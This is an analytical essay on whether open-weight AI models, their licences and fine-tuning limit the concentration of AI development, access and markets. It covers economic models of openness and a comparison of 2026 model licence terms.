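# Open weights, licensing and fine-tuning as a check on the concentration of AI

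## How AI capabilities spread, and what concentration means

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights on machines that they or their partners control, so these models are called closed. Training a model this strong costs so much that few companies attempt it, and many people worry that those few could raise prices, decide who may use AI and for what, or withdraw it. Open weights, commercial licences and fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) let others obtain much of the same capability without training a model from scratch. Economists, AI companies and governments disagree about whether this does much to limit concentration, and about how much it reduces safety.

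Part of the disagreement is over what "concentration" means. It can mean that few organisations can train frontier models (the most capable at a given date), that few firms earn the revenue, or that few parties can cut off a user's access. Releasing a model's weights can change one of these a lot while barely affecting another.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. To train the model, the developer has the program predict the next piece of a text, then adjusts billions of weights so that later predictions are slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

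Memory largely determines who can run which models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) explains that during inference, the use of a finished model, a computer has to stream the weights from memory to the processor for every token (a word or part of one) it produces. On a personal machine, this often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which is called quantization and loses some precision, reduces that to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The free program llama.cpp made this practical in March 2023 for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analysts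 at RedMonk, calls it impractical to run locally. Anyone may download such a model, but most people who use it will still go through somebody else's data centre.

Fine-tuning is a step between training and inference that continues training a base model on new data, such as legal drafts or text in a minority language. It takes far less computing than the original training run. Some methods leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. People publish the results as derivatives, along with models made by merging or compressing other models.

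### How a model leaves its developer

The table lists five ways developers can share a model, in decreasing order of how much control they keep.

| Route | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model in an app, or send it requests from other software through a programming interface (API) | Nearly everything: it can refuse a customer, filter requests, raise prices, alter the model or retire it |
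| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on the recipient's own data, inside the developer's service | The data it accepts, and all later use, since the altered weights stay on its machines |
| Commercial licence | Run the model or resell access to it, within a contract | New versions, renewal, and uses outside the contract |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model offline, copy it, fine-tune it, strip out its safeguards, pass altered versions on | Future releases; it can also sue over uses that the licence forbids |
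| Full release with code and data | All of the above, and also study how the training went and repeat it, given enough computing power | Future releases |

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the developer of a closed model as prohibiting, mediating or overseeing any change to it. The developer loses this control once the weights are public, along with many of its safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of closed frontier models rely on a mix of special training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of their usage policies. Only the effects of the training remain in a downloaded copy. The classifiers and enforcement don't apply to private copies because they run on the developer's own servers.

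The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a publisher of open weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people install it. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. Taking a model down does not remove the copies that people have already saved.

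Hosted fine-tuning may fall between hosted access and downloaded weights in the quality of its results, but it leaves users as dependent on the provider as hosted access does. A hospital that adapts a closed model to its notes loses the adapted model when the service ends, whereas it would keep a model adapted from downloaded weights.

A full release comes closest to what programmers mean by open source. Most models labelled open source do not qualify, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, or attach conditions that open-source licences do not permit.

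Capability can also spread in ways the developer didn't choose. In distillation, a company trains a model on another model's answers to millions of questions. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it with American models, accusations that RedMonk describes as unsubstantiated. Where this happens, hosted access spreads more capability than the first row of the table suggests, because a customer needs only the model's answers. Thieves could also take the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

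### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration of development concerns who can train a frontier model, and it tends to reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. The fixed costs favour firms that can finance a large project internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

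Control over access is the power to refuse or withdraw a model, and governments can hold it as well as companies. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after a US export-control order restricted access by nationality. The Next Web reports that it did so because enforcing the restriction across a shared cloud service was impractical.

Market concentration is about who holds the usage or the revenue, and competition authorities have a standard measure for it, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

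$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Squaring each firm's market share gives large firms extra weight. One firm with half the market adds 2,500 points to the score, while five firms with a tenth each add 500 in total. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets scoring between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

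In an invented market, three companies train chatbots and sell access to them. A has 50 percent of the usage, B has 30 and C has 20, so the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. C then publishes its weights. Ten hosting companies run C's model on their own machines, charge less than all three companies, and win 4 percent of the market each. A drops to 30 percent, B to 20, and C, which now competes against its own model, to 10. The index falls to 900 + 400 + 100 + (10 × 16) = 1,560, which moves the market from highly concentrated to moderately concentrated.

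If we count usage by model instead, C's model now handles half (C's own 10 percent plus the hosts' 40), A's handles 30 percent and B's 20, and the index is 3,800 again. The exact match is contrived, but the gap between the two ways of counting is a problem for anyone who measures this market. There are still only three companies able to train such a model. C can no longer cut off the hosts' customers, but A and B can cut off their own customers as easily as before.

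Half the usage in this market runs on C's model, but C collects money on only a tenth of the usage. A company in that position needs some other reason to publish its model, such as selling chips or cloud services, and it may stop publishing when that reason goes away.

The index also depends on how the market is defined. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* starts from shares of products within a relevant market, and treats a high score as a presumption that evidence can rebut. The relevant market for AI models is far from obvious. Revenue figures, for example, leave out people who run downloaded models at home, because they pay no one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instead applies the index to downloads from Hugging Face, the closest available stand-in for adoption. It finds that power there has moved from large companies towards unaffiliated users and community developers,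 with a possible new consolidation around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Closed models can't be downloaded, so this measure doesn't show how open models fare against them.

### The claim and the main objections

The strongest case for open weights has three parts. The first is that they let users leave a supplier. A customer who dislikes a price rise or a change in the model can move to a copy that no one else controls, and that possibility restrains the seller even if few customers leave. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a web forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that members value working offline, keeping sensitive data at home and avoiding silent updates. They also complained of steep learning curves, weaker models and inadequate hardware, which make switching less attractive.

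Open weights also let new entrants, such as start-ups and universities, begin with a finished model and spend their money on adapting it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models and the number of organisations making them have both grown faster than their closed equivalents. It also reports that in one marketplace the open share moves with relative price and capability, as one would expect if open and closed models compete.

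Open weights also prevent anyone from switching a model off for everyone. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns that a few closed models are single points of failure, and the shutdown of June 2026 clearly illustrates this. A government could still have outlawed the use of a published model, but it could not have made the copies stop working.

Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the letter, agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Its agreement deserves more weight than praise from a company that sells the hardware to run open models, because Anthropic loses business to those models.

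Most of the academic criticism concerns development. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* argues that discussions of openness often overlook the heavy concentration in large-scale AI and wrongly apply ideas from free software. In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, Slater and Masiello (2023) point out that a programmer with the source code can change any of it, while a developer who builds on LLaMA is stuck with the choices Meta made in training it. They also cite the web browser Firefox, an open alternative that spurred progress in the browser market and gave people more choice, although usage is still highly concentrated. Lee and colleagues find a related pattern even in software for running models at home. Individual volunteers made about 65 percent of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its earliest quarters but about 30 percent by 2026, as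 corporate contributors and the core team took over. The founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

This criticism seems close to decisive against the idea that open weights spread the ability to build frontier models. It has much less force against the idea that they hold down prices, which requires only a rival model good enough for the job at hand. Slater and Masiello leave open how many jobs such a model can do.

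Developers can also stop releasing weights or tighten the terms. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what developers open, when and on what conditions. Developers keep that power after publishing a model. Meta went from downloadable Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached tighter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, though Alibaba has moved in the opposite direction with one of its smaller models. Old weights remain usable after such changes, but they fall behind newer models, so switching to them becomes less useful over time.

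The remaining objection concerns safety. The best argument for open weights rests on the fact that nobody can switch a model off for its users, but this also means nobody can switch it off for a criminal who has removed its safeguards. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recognises that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

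### What the evidence can show

*When Openness Fails* (2025) distinguishes between the properties of a release (such as its licence and files), what people can then do with it, and the effects that openness is supposed to have. A release can have all the right properties and still not let people modify the model, and people may be able to modify it without gaining any autonomy. This distinction helps to sort the evidence, because most of the available evidence concerns a different level from most of the claims.

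Licence texts set out what a recipient may do with a model, not whether anyone does it. Benchmark scores indicate whether a downloaded model could replace a closed one on the tested tasks, but a buyer also cares about speed, support and how hard it is to switch. Download counts indicate interest but do not show how much a model is used, because a single download may serve a million people or never be opened. Records from services that route paid requests to many models are a closer measure of use, though they cover only those services' customers and therefore omit people who run models privately.

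Share prices after a release reflect what investors expect to happen to profits, but they also reflect other news from that week, and investors can be wrong. Fine-tuning experiments can show that a team with a given budget added a skill to a model or removed a safeguard from it, but not how many people outside the laboratory will do the same. Reports of a single shutdown or attack prove that such an event can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does, particularly since the press tends to report the dramatic cases.

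The hardest thing to observe is what would have happened without the release. A closed developer that cuts its prices a month after a rival publishes weights might have cut them anyway, and a criminal who used an open model might have managed with a search engine. Economists try to estimate the difference by modelling how firms would behave with and without an open rival, but the results depend on their assumptions about costs, customers and the reasons for publishing.

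## What economic theory predicts about openness and competition

Training a model costs a developer the same however many people use it, and serving each additional user costs very little by comparison. Economists expect markets with such costs to end up with few sellers. Suppose customers pay AI developers a total of $2 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and that keeping up with the frontier costs each developer $500 million a year. At most four developers can cover their costs, and probably fewer, since competition among four would lower prices and shrink the $2 billion. A growing market may not make room for more, because developers can respond to growth by spending more to train larger models.

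Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to recover the cost of training. Companies that download and host the model only have to cover their running costs. Competition between them pushes the price down towards those costs, so customers' payments no longer finance the next model.

### Why a company would give a model away

One reason for a company to publish its model's weights is to sell more of a complement, a product people use with the model, such as chips or cloud computing. When one of two complements gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, credit the economist Leisten with a formal version of this argument, in which publishing is profitable if services such as hosting earn enough and outside applications increase demand for them.

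A hypothetical cloud company could earn $200 million a year by selling access to its model. If it publishes the weights instead, spending on hosting rises by $3 billion across all providers. With 30 percent of the hosting market and a profit margin of 25 percent, the company gains $225 million, so it should publish. With 10 percent of the market, it gains only $75 million and should keep the model closed. Companies that already hold a large share of a neighbouring market therefore have the most to gain from giving models away.

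A company may also publish its model to weaken a rival. If the model is slightly worse than the leader's, few people would have paid much for it, but offering it for free limits what the leader can charge. This incentive declines as the company's model approaches the frontier, and Jamison and Yu cite work by Habibi that found some evidence of this.

The remaining motive is to gain adopters. Outside developers who build on a model find its faults and publish training recipes and data, which the owner can use in its next model. Contributors to Linux, the free operating system, improve the program itself, but people who fine-tune a language model mostly help improve its successor, so the owner has to wait a generation for the benefit.

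### A model of openness and lock-in

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask how open a developer would choose to be if it knew a competitor was coming. In the November 2026 version, an incumbent developer supplies a model to one deployer, which adapts it into an application for users. An entrant with an equally capable model arrives in the second of two periods, and the deployer then decides whether to switch.

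Openness here means anything that makes a model cheaper to adapt, including published weights, documentation, tools and the right to make changes. The incumbent can be very open and still charge a fee, because the deployer pays for a hosted service. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud.

In the first period the incumbent sets a fee, either high or low, and a level of openness $\eta_1$ between zero and some maximum. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. Better applications attract proportionally more use, so a single number, $Q_1$, stands for effort, quality and usage. Adapting the model to quality $Q_1$ costs

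$$\frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Greater openness lowers the cost, and so does experience. A team that has run a model for a year knows where it fails and how to test it. In the second period this experience divides the cost of staying with the incumbent by $1+kQ_1$, where $k$ measures how strongly the deployer learns from use.

Switching has an advantage of its own. Some of what the incumbent published also helps with the entrant's model, so the cost of adapting that model falls by a factor of $1+\eta_1$. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The two share an architecture, and a deployer moving from one to the other can keep much of its training software. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open fully, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

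$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

or in words, if what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as what the incumbent has made public.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits its openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model heavily, learns a lot about it and stays even though the incumbent is fairly open.

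The table applies the paper's formulas to the parameter values in its main example: the deployer earns 5 per unit of usage, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, $c$ is 1 and maximum openness is 1.5. The figures are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and do not come from market data. Welfare is the sum of all the firms' profits and the users' benefit, and leaves out safety.

| Learning $k$ | Strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period usage | Second-period supplier | Welfare | Welfare if full openness is compulsory |
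|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent | 56 | 154 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | Incumbent | 61 | 154 |
| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.9 | Incumbent | 134 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent | 159 | 154 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning, measured by $k$, gets stronger. When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being nearly closed, and it would lose too much first-period usage. Above $k = 0.192$, the second-period revenue from keeping the deployer outweighs that loss, and openness drops from 1.5 to about a third of one unit. As $k$ rises further, the deployer's experience gives it more reason to stay, so the incumbent can publish a little more without losing it. Above $k = 0.237$, the incumbent gains by cutting its fee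 to build up that experience faster, and openness jumps.

Openness is not a reliable sign of competition, because the incumbent is most open when it has given up on keeping its customer and nearly as open when the customer is most firmly tied to its model. An observer would have to look at fees and at whether customers ever leave to tell these situations apart.

### When compulsory openness backfires

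If a government requires full openness in this model, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, whatever fee it charges, so it charges the high fee while it can. Under Harvest, it already did this. Under Defend, the rule helps because the fee stays the same, adaptation gets cheaper, and the deployer moves to an AI model that suits it better. At $k = 0.20$, welfare almost triples.

Under Dominate, the incumbent kept its fee low to retain the deployer, but it now has no reason to. At $k = 0.26$, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period usage falls from 5.4 to 3.1. First-period welfare falls by about 13. The entrant's cheaper adaptation adds back about 8 in the second period, for a net loss of roughly 5. Xu and colleagues call such a loss an openness trap.

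With these parameters, the trap begins when $k$ is about 0.257. The analysis stops applying above 0.267, because full openness would no longer guarantee that the deployer leaves. Even at that limit, the loss is about 9 percent of welfare. Nobody has measured $k$ in a real market, so the narrow range does not make the trap improbable. But the loss occurs only where the developer has already opened almost completely voluntarily, and it is much smaller than the gain from opening up a developer that was holding back.

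The trap also works only if the deployer has to pay the incumbent's fee. Xu and colleagues leave out self-hosting and rival hosts. This is a large omission when weights are published, because customers could then switch away from a developer that quintupled its hosting fee. The trap therefore seems a better argument against requiring documentation than against requiring the release of weights.

The trap can also disappear if experience is portable, so that some of what the deployer learned from the incumbent's model makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. The incumbent then has to restrict openness more tightly to keep its customer, which makes Dominate less profitable, and a deployer that does switch brings useful knowledge with it. In the main example, the trap disappears once the learning coefficient for the entrant's model exceeds about 0.005. The coefficient for the incumbent's own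 model at which the trap begins is more than fifty times as large. Xu and colleagues caution that the 0.005 figure is not an estimate of how much knowledge transfers in practice. Still, very little transfer is enough to overturn the result, and some seems likely because developers already use common software to fine-tune many different models.

Ordinary running costs can have the same effect. In a slightly different example, with a high fee of 2.25 and $k = 0.26$, the rule lowers welfare if the deployer has no other costs per unit of usage, but raises it if computing and similar expenses take up 5 percent of the deployer's revenue.

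Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the learning effect by giving comparable teams different amounts of experience with one model, then recording what it costs each team to adapt that model or a rival's to a new task. Until someone does this, the trap is an untested possibility and weak grounds for opposing a disclosure rule.

In the basic model the entrant always arrives, so the model leaves out much of what people mean by concentration. In an extension, the entrant must first pay a fixed cost. When that cost is in an intermediate range, the incumbent can publish so little that entry becomes unprofitable, and then charge the high fee in the second period too. A rule that ends this exclusion raises welfare in the main example, even after subtracting the cost of entry.

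Xu and colleagues also consider a merger between the incumbent and the deployer. The internal fee disappears and the merged company opens its model fully, but it commits itself to using that model. Welfare rises when learning is strong but can fall when it is weak, because the deployer would otherwise have switched to a model that was cheaper to adapt. They also find that a small subsidy for using AI can backfire by moving the incumbent from Dominate to Defend. In one of their examples, the government pays 0.5 per unit of usage, and over a certain range of $k$ the incumbent raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. After the subsidy, the deployer pays 2.0 instead of 0.8, for a less open model.

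These fee responses are abrupt partly because the incumbent can choose only two fees. The deployer is also assumed to be short-sighted, setting its effort to maximise the current period's profit and ignoring what it will learn. A deployer that planned ahead might invest in adaptation even without a low fee, or might avoid becoming dependent.

### Evidence on developers' motives

Jamison and Yu try to infer from actual releases why developers make their models as open as they do. They follow 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, counting how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model every month. They score each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference.

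First they estimate how openness relates to adoption. The effect depends on the model's quality $q$, which they take from a benchmark index scaled between 0 and 1:

$$\text{effect of openness on log adoption} = 6.453 - 14.923\,q$$

More openness goes with more adoption for models with a quality score below about 0.43, and with less adoption above that. The median observation scores 0.169, and the best model in the data scores 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for strong models because they need so much hardware that few people can run them privately, but they have not tested this explanation.

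They also estimate that a hundred more developers adopting a model is associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the score of the owner's next model, roughly a third of the standard deviation across models. This estimate quantifies the adopter motive, but it rests on 62 pairs of successive models from a handful of owners and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The association may also arise simply because companies with popular models have more money to spend on the next one.

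The last step assumes that each developer opens its model up to the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

$$\text{marginal cost} = \phi X_1 + \nu X_2$$

$X_1$ is the additional adoption that slightly more openness brings now, and $X_2$ is the resulting improvement in the next model. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\nu$ measure how much the developer values each. Jamison and Yu estimate a small, imprecise $\phi$ and a clearly positive $\nu$. They report that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that developers must be publishing mainly for the long term.

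The estimate is less reliable than it sounds. Nobody observes the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu first calculate the cost implied by a $\phi$ of 2.5. They then use that cost to estimate $\phi$, and get 0.03. Repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated values of $\phi$ agreed was numerically unstable. They acknowledge that $X_2$ is close to a rescaled version of $X_1$ in their data, which makes it hard to tell present from future benefits. When they start from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5, the long-run component remains necessary, but its coefficient is 0.05 in one case and about 3,449 in the other.

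Some of the openness scores also look wrong. Jamison and Yu give DeepSeek-R1's licence half marks, but Xu and colleagues record it as an MIT licence, which gets full marks under the scoring rules. Jamison and Yu also give full marks to the licence of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, although their rules name Llama licences as an example of half marks.

More importantly for the question of concentration, every model in the data has published weights. The estimate therefore covers only differences in openness among companies that had already decided to publish, not their reasons for publishing. It also leaves out the possibility that a company publishes to hurt a closed rival, since closed models appear only as part of an outside option.

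When Jamison and Yu estimate the short-term value separately for four of the owners, only Qwen's is clearly positive. This fits the complement argument, since Qwen belongs to Alibaba, which sells cloud services, but with four owners the evidence is no more than suggestive.

### Rewarding openness through regulation

A government can also reward openness by exempting open models from other obligations, as the EU's AI Act does for some requirements. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study whether developers accept such an offer. In their analysis, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and what a developer pays if it falls short. The developer and a specialist company agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist fine-tunes it.

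Opening a model makes fine-tuning cheaper and shifts hosting costs to the specialist that fine-tunes it. The developer also loses licensing income, which only a gain in reputation replaces. Without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed, because they can sell them without the specialist's improvements.

Regulation can benefit both the developer of a weak model and the specialist that improves it. In one example, the model starts with a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps it closed, the specialist improves it very little, and each gets a payoff of about 0.048. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05, the developer opens the model, performance rises to 0.27, and the payoffs rise to 0.058 for the developer and 0.109 for the specialist.

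Opening the model is profitable for the developer, but the developer still needs the penalty to make its promise to open believable. This is because the companies agree on the revenue split before the developer chooses how open to be. In the regulated outcome, the developer gets 97 percent of whatever revenue remains subject to the agreement. Without the penalty, a specialist would be foolish to accept that split, since the developer could then close the model and take nearly everything.

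Substituting the example's numbers into the payoff formulas shows that, with this split, a penalty of about 0.035 would be enough. The general formula Qiu and colleagues derive for the boundary gives about 0.2, which conflicts with their own example. The formula seems to be wrong because it assumes the model ends up equally good whether or not it is open. They are still right about the broader point that a penalty below the threshold has no effect except to make closed developers pay it.

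When the model is stronger, openness helps the specialist at the developer's expense, and a demanding threshold with a high penalty can drive the developer out of the market. So a definition of open source that worked well for weak models could need much higher penalties as models improve, or could stop having any effect.

Qiu and colleagues model only one developer, and the specialist cannot switch to another. They can therefore show how regulation divides revenue between a developer and those who build on its model, but not whether it lets more developers survive. They also leave out safety risks, and their developer has no chips or cloud services to sell. A developer that sold such complements would presumably be more willing to open even strong models.

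### Who gains when the model is free

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI and can make it worse. People who build on an open model still need computing power as a complement, and a few companies own most of it. They also use programming frameworks such as PyTorch, which Meta originally developed, so their work fits easily into the systems of the company that started the framework. Large technology companies absorbed many earlier open-source projects in similar ways.

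Textbook economics supports part of this. Suppose one company owns the only good model and another owns the only suitable computers. Running costs are zero, and the number of customers is 12 minus the total price of using both. If the companies set their prices separately, each charges 4, and four customers pay 8 in total. If the model then becomes free, the owner of the computers raises its price to 6, and six customers pay 6 each. Its profit rises from 16 to 36.

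Customers are better off in this example, and the owner of the computers is much better off. Widder, Whittaker and West are right that free models can enrich whoever controls the computing power. Supporters of open weights are also right that prices fall, even in this extreme case of a monopoly over computing.

The best reply to the critics is that if every model were closed, the same companies would still own the computing power, and customers would have to pay the model developer's margin as well. Open weights also put some pressure on hosts, because customers can move a model elsewhere. These benefits don't depend on the publisher having good intentions.

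The reply is convincing about prices and control over access. It is weaker on who can train frontier models, because it takes the ownership of computing power as given. If the owner in the example spends its additional profit on more computers and a better model, the free model helps to fund its lead. The complement argument predicts that cloud and hardware providers will support open weights, and Xu and colleagues note that some signed the industry letter in favour of them.

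How much users benefit from open weights depends heavily on competition between hosts and between chip makers. A company with no rivals in either market can charge more and so take part of what customers save on the model. A government that wanted open weights to lower prices would therefore have to pay attention to those markets too.

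## What the licences allow

The economic case for open weights depends on anyone who downloads a model being allowed to sell access to it, so that hosts compete and prices fall. Many open-weight models have licences borrowed from free software, which allow this. But several of the largest models of 2026 have licences that require big hosting companies to reach an agreement with the developer first. Few customers can run models of that size themselves, so this restriction affects nearly everyone who uses them.

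### From free software to hosting fees

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the licensed material, as long as each copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 gives much the same rights, adds permission to use the contributors' patents, and requires people who change a file to mark the change. A company of any size can fine-tune a model released under either licence, keep the result secret and sell access to it without paying the developer.

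Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for its model Kimi K2, keeps the MIT wording but adds the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Few companies are large enough to be affected.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, from July 2026, keeps the display rule and adds a restriction on "Model as a Service" businesses. These businesses give customers access to a model, for example through an API, and let them control its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, the company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. Internal use is exempt, and so is access through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosts.

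The limit counts all the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. A company over the limit needs an agreement for any commercial use of the model, even if it doesn't plan to host K3 for others. The licence doesn't list a price for the agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Alibaba's licence terms vary within a single generation of models. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the model with 27 billion weights has the standard Apache licence, while the largest, with 2.4 trillion, has a custom one. According to Vercel, which offers the large model to its customers, providers earning more than $50 million in twelve months must get a commercial licence from Alibaba Cloud.

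The strictest terms apply to a model between the two, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to a copy of the Qwen Community License 1.0 that a user posted on the model's Qwen page, hosting businesses need a separate licence whatever their revenue. So does any company that offers a stand-alone AI product designed mainly for coding or office work, either itself or through an affiliate, even if that product is a small part of its business. Alibaba names its own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A start-up would need Alibaba's permission to build a rival to Qoder on this model, but not to build a translation tool.

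Meta also moved from a limit that affected very few companies to one that affects most hosts. Forkast reports that the Llama licence allows free commercial use by companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has a limit of $20 million in yearly revenue, counted across affiliates, for businesses that offer access to the model.

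Amazon chose the same $20 million revenue threshold for Ergo, its first open-weight model, in December 2026. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that developers may modify Ergo and use it in commercial products, subject to an acceptable use policy. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) adds that the licence restricts resale by companies with annual revenue above that amount.

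| Licence or model | What it allows free of charge | Who needs a separate agreement | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Run, modify, redistribute, sell | Nobody | Keep the notice |
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss) | Run, modify, redistribute, sell | Nobody | Keep notices, mark changes |
| Llama community licence | Commercial use | Companies with 700 million monthly users or more | Display "Built with Llama" |
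| Kimi K2 | Run, modify, redistribute, sell | Nobody | Display the name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month |
| Kimi K3 | Run, modify, redistribute, sell | Groups with a hosting business and over $20 million in 12 months | Same display rule as K2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Run, modify, redistribute, sell | All hosting businesses and makers of coding or office assistants | Same display rule as K2 |
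| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Commercial use below the threshold | Model providers earning over $50 million in 12 months | None reported |
| Muse Spark Open | Run, fine-tune, build products | Groups with over $20 million in 12 months that offer access | None reported |
| Ergo | Run, modify, build products | Resellers with over $20 million a year | Acceptable use policy |

Whether a licence lets people use one model to train another matters more for the concentration of development. MIT, Apache 2.0, the K3 licence and the Qwen Community License do not ban this, and Financial Express reports that Meta permits developers to distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open. RedMonk notes that many other licences are open in most respects but restrict training and distillation to protect the developer from competitors. Even without a ban, a would-be rival has to pay for the computing power.

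Hosting restrictions can raise prices for customers. If Moonshot charges hosts a share of their revenue, the hosts can't lower their prices to their running costs. When K3's weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts. Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Fees to Moonshot could explain this, but so could the high cost of running such a large model, or hosts copying Moonshot's launch price.

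A hosting fee can also be the reason a developer publishes. The hypothetical cloud company in the previous section, with 10 percent of the hosting market, kept its model closed because publishing would have cost it $200 million a year and brought in only $75 million. Suppose its licence also charges other hosts a tenth of their revenue from the model. They earn $2.7 billion of the $3 billion in new hosting revenue, so the fee brings in $270 million and raises the company's total gain to $345 million, which is more than the cost of publishing. This calculation ignores the fee's effect on the amount of hosting, which it would reduce somewhat in practice. Customers are worse off than under an MIT licence but probably better off than if the model had stayed closed.

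### A start-up that outgrows its licence

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model on contracts and court filings, hosts it on rented machines and sells law firms access through an API. Its revenue is $0.5 million in the first month and rises by $0.2 million a month, reaching a total of $19.2 million after a year. In month 13 it earns $2.9 million, which brings revenue over the latest 12 months (months 2 to 13) to $21.6 million.

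If the start-up built on Qwen3.8-27B, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, it owes Alibaba nothing before or after that month. If it gives customers the altered weights, it has to include the licence and notices and mark its changes. Those duties don't apply if it only sells access to the model.

If the start-up built on Kimi K3, its only duties in the first year would be to obey the law and keep the notice with the copies. In month 13 it would need an agreement with Moonshot, and the licence sets no grace period or price. By then the start-up would have customers and a year's work invested in the model, so Moonshot could ask for more than at the start, and a careful start-up would therefore negotiate early. The display rule would matter much later, since at this rate of growth the start-up would take more than eight years to reach $20 million in a single month.

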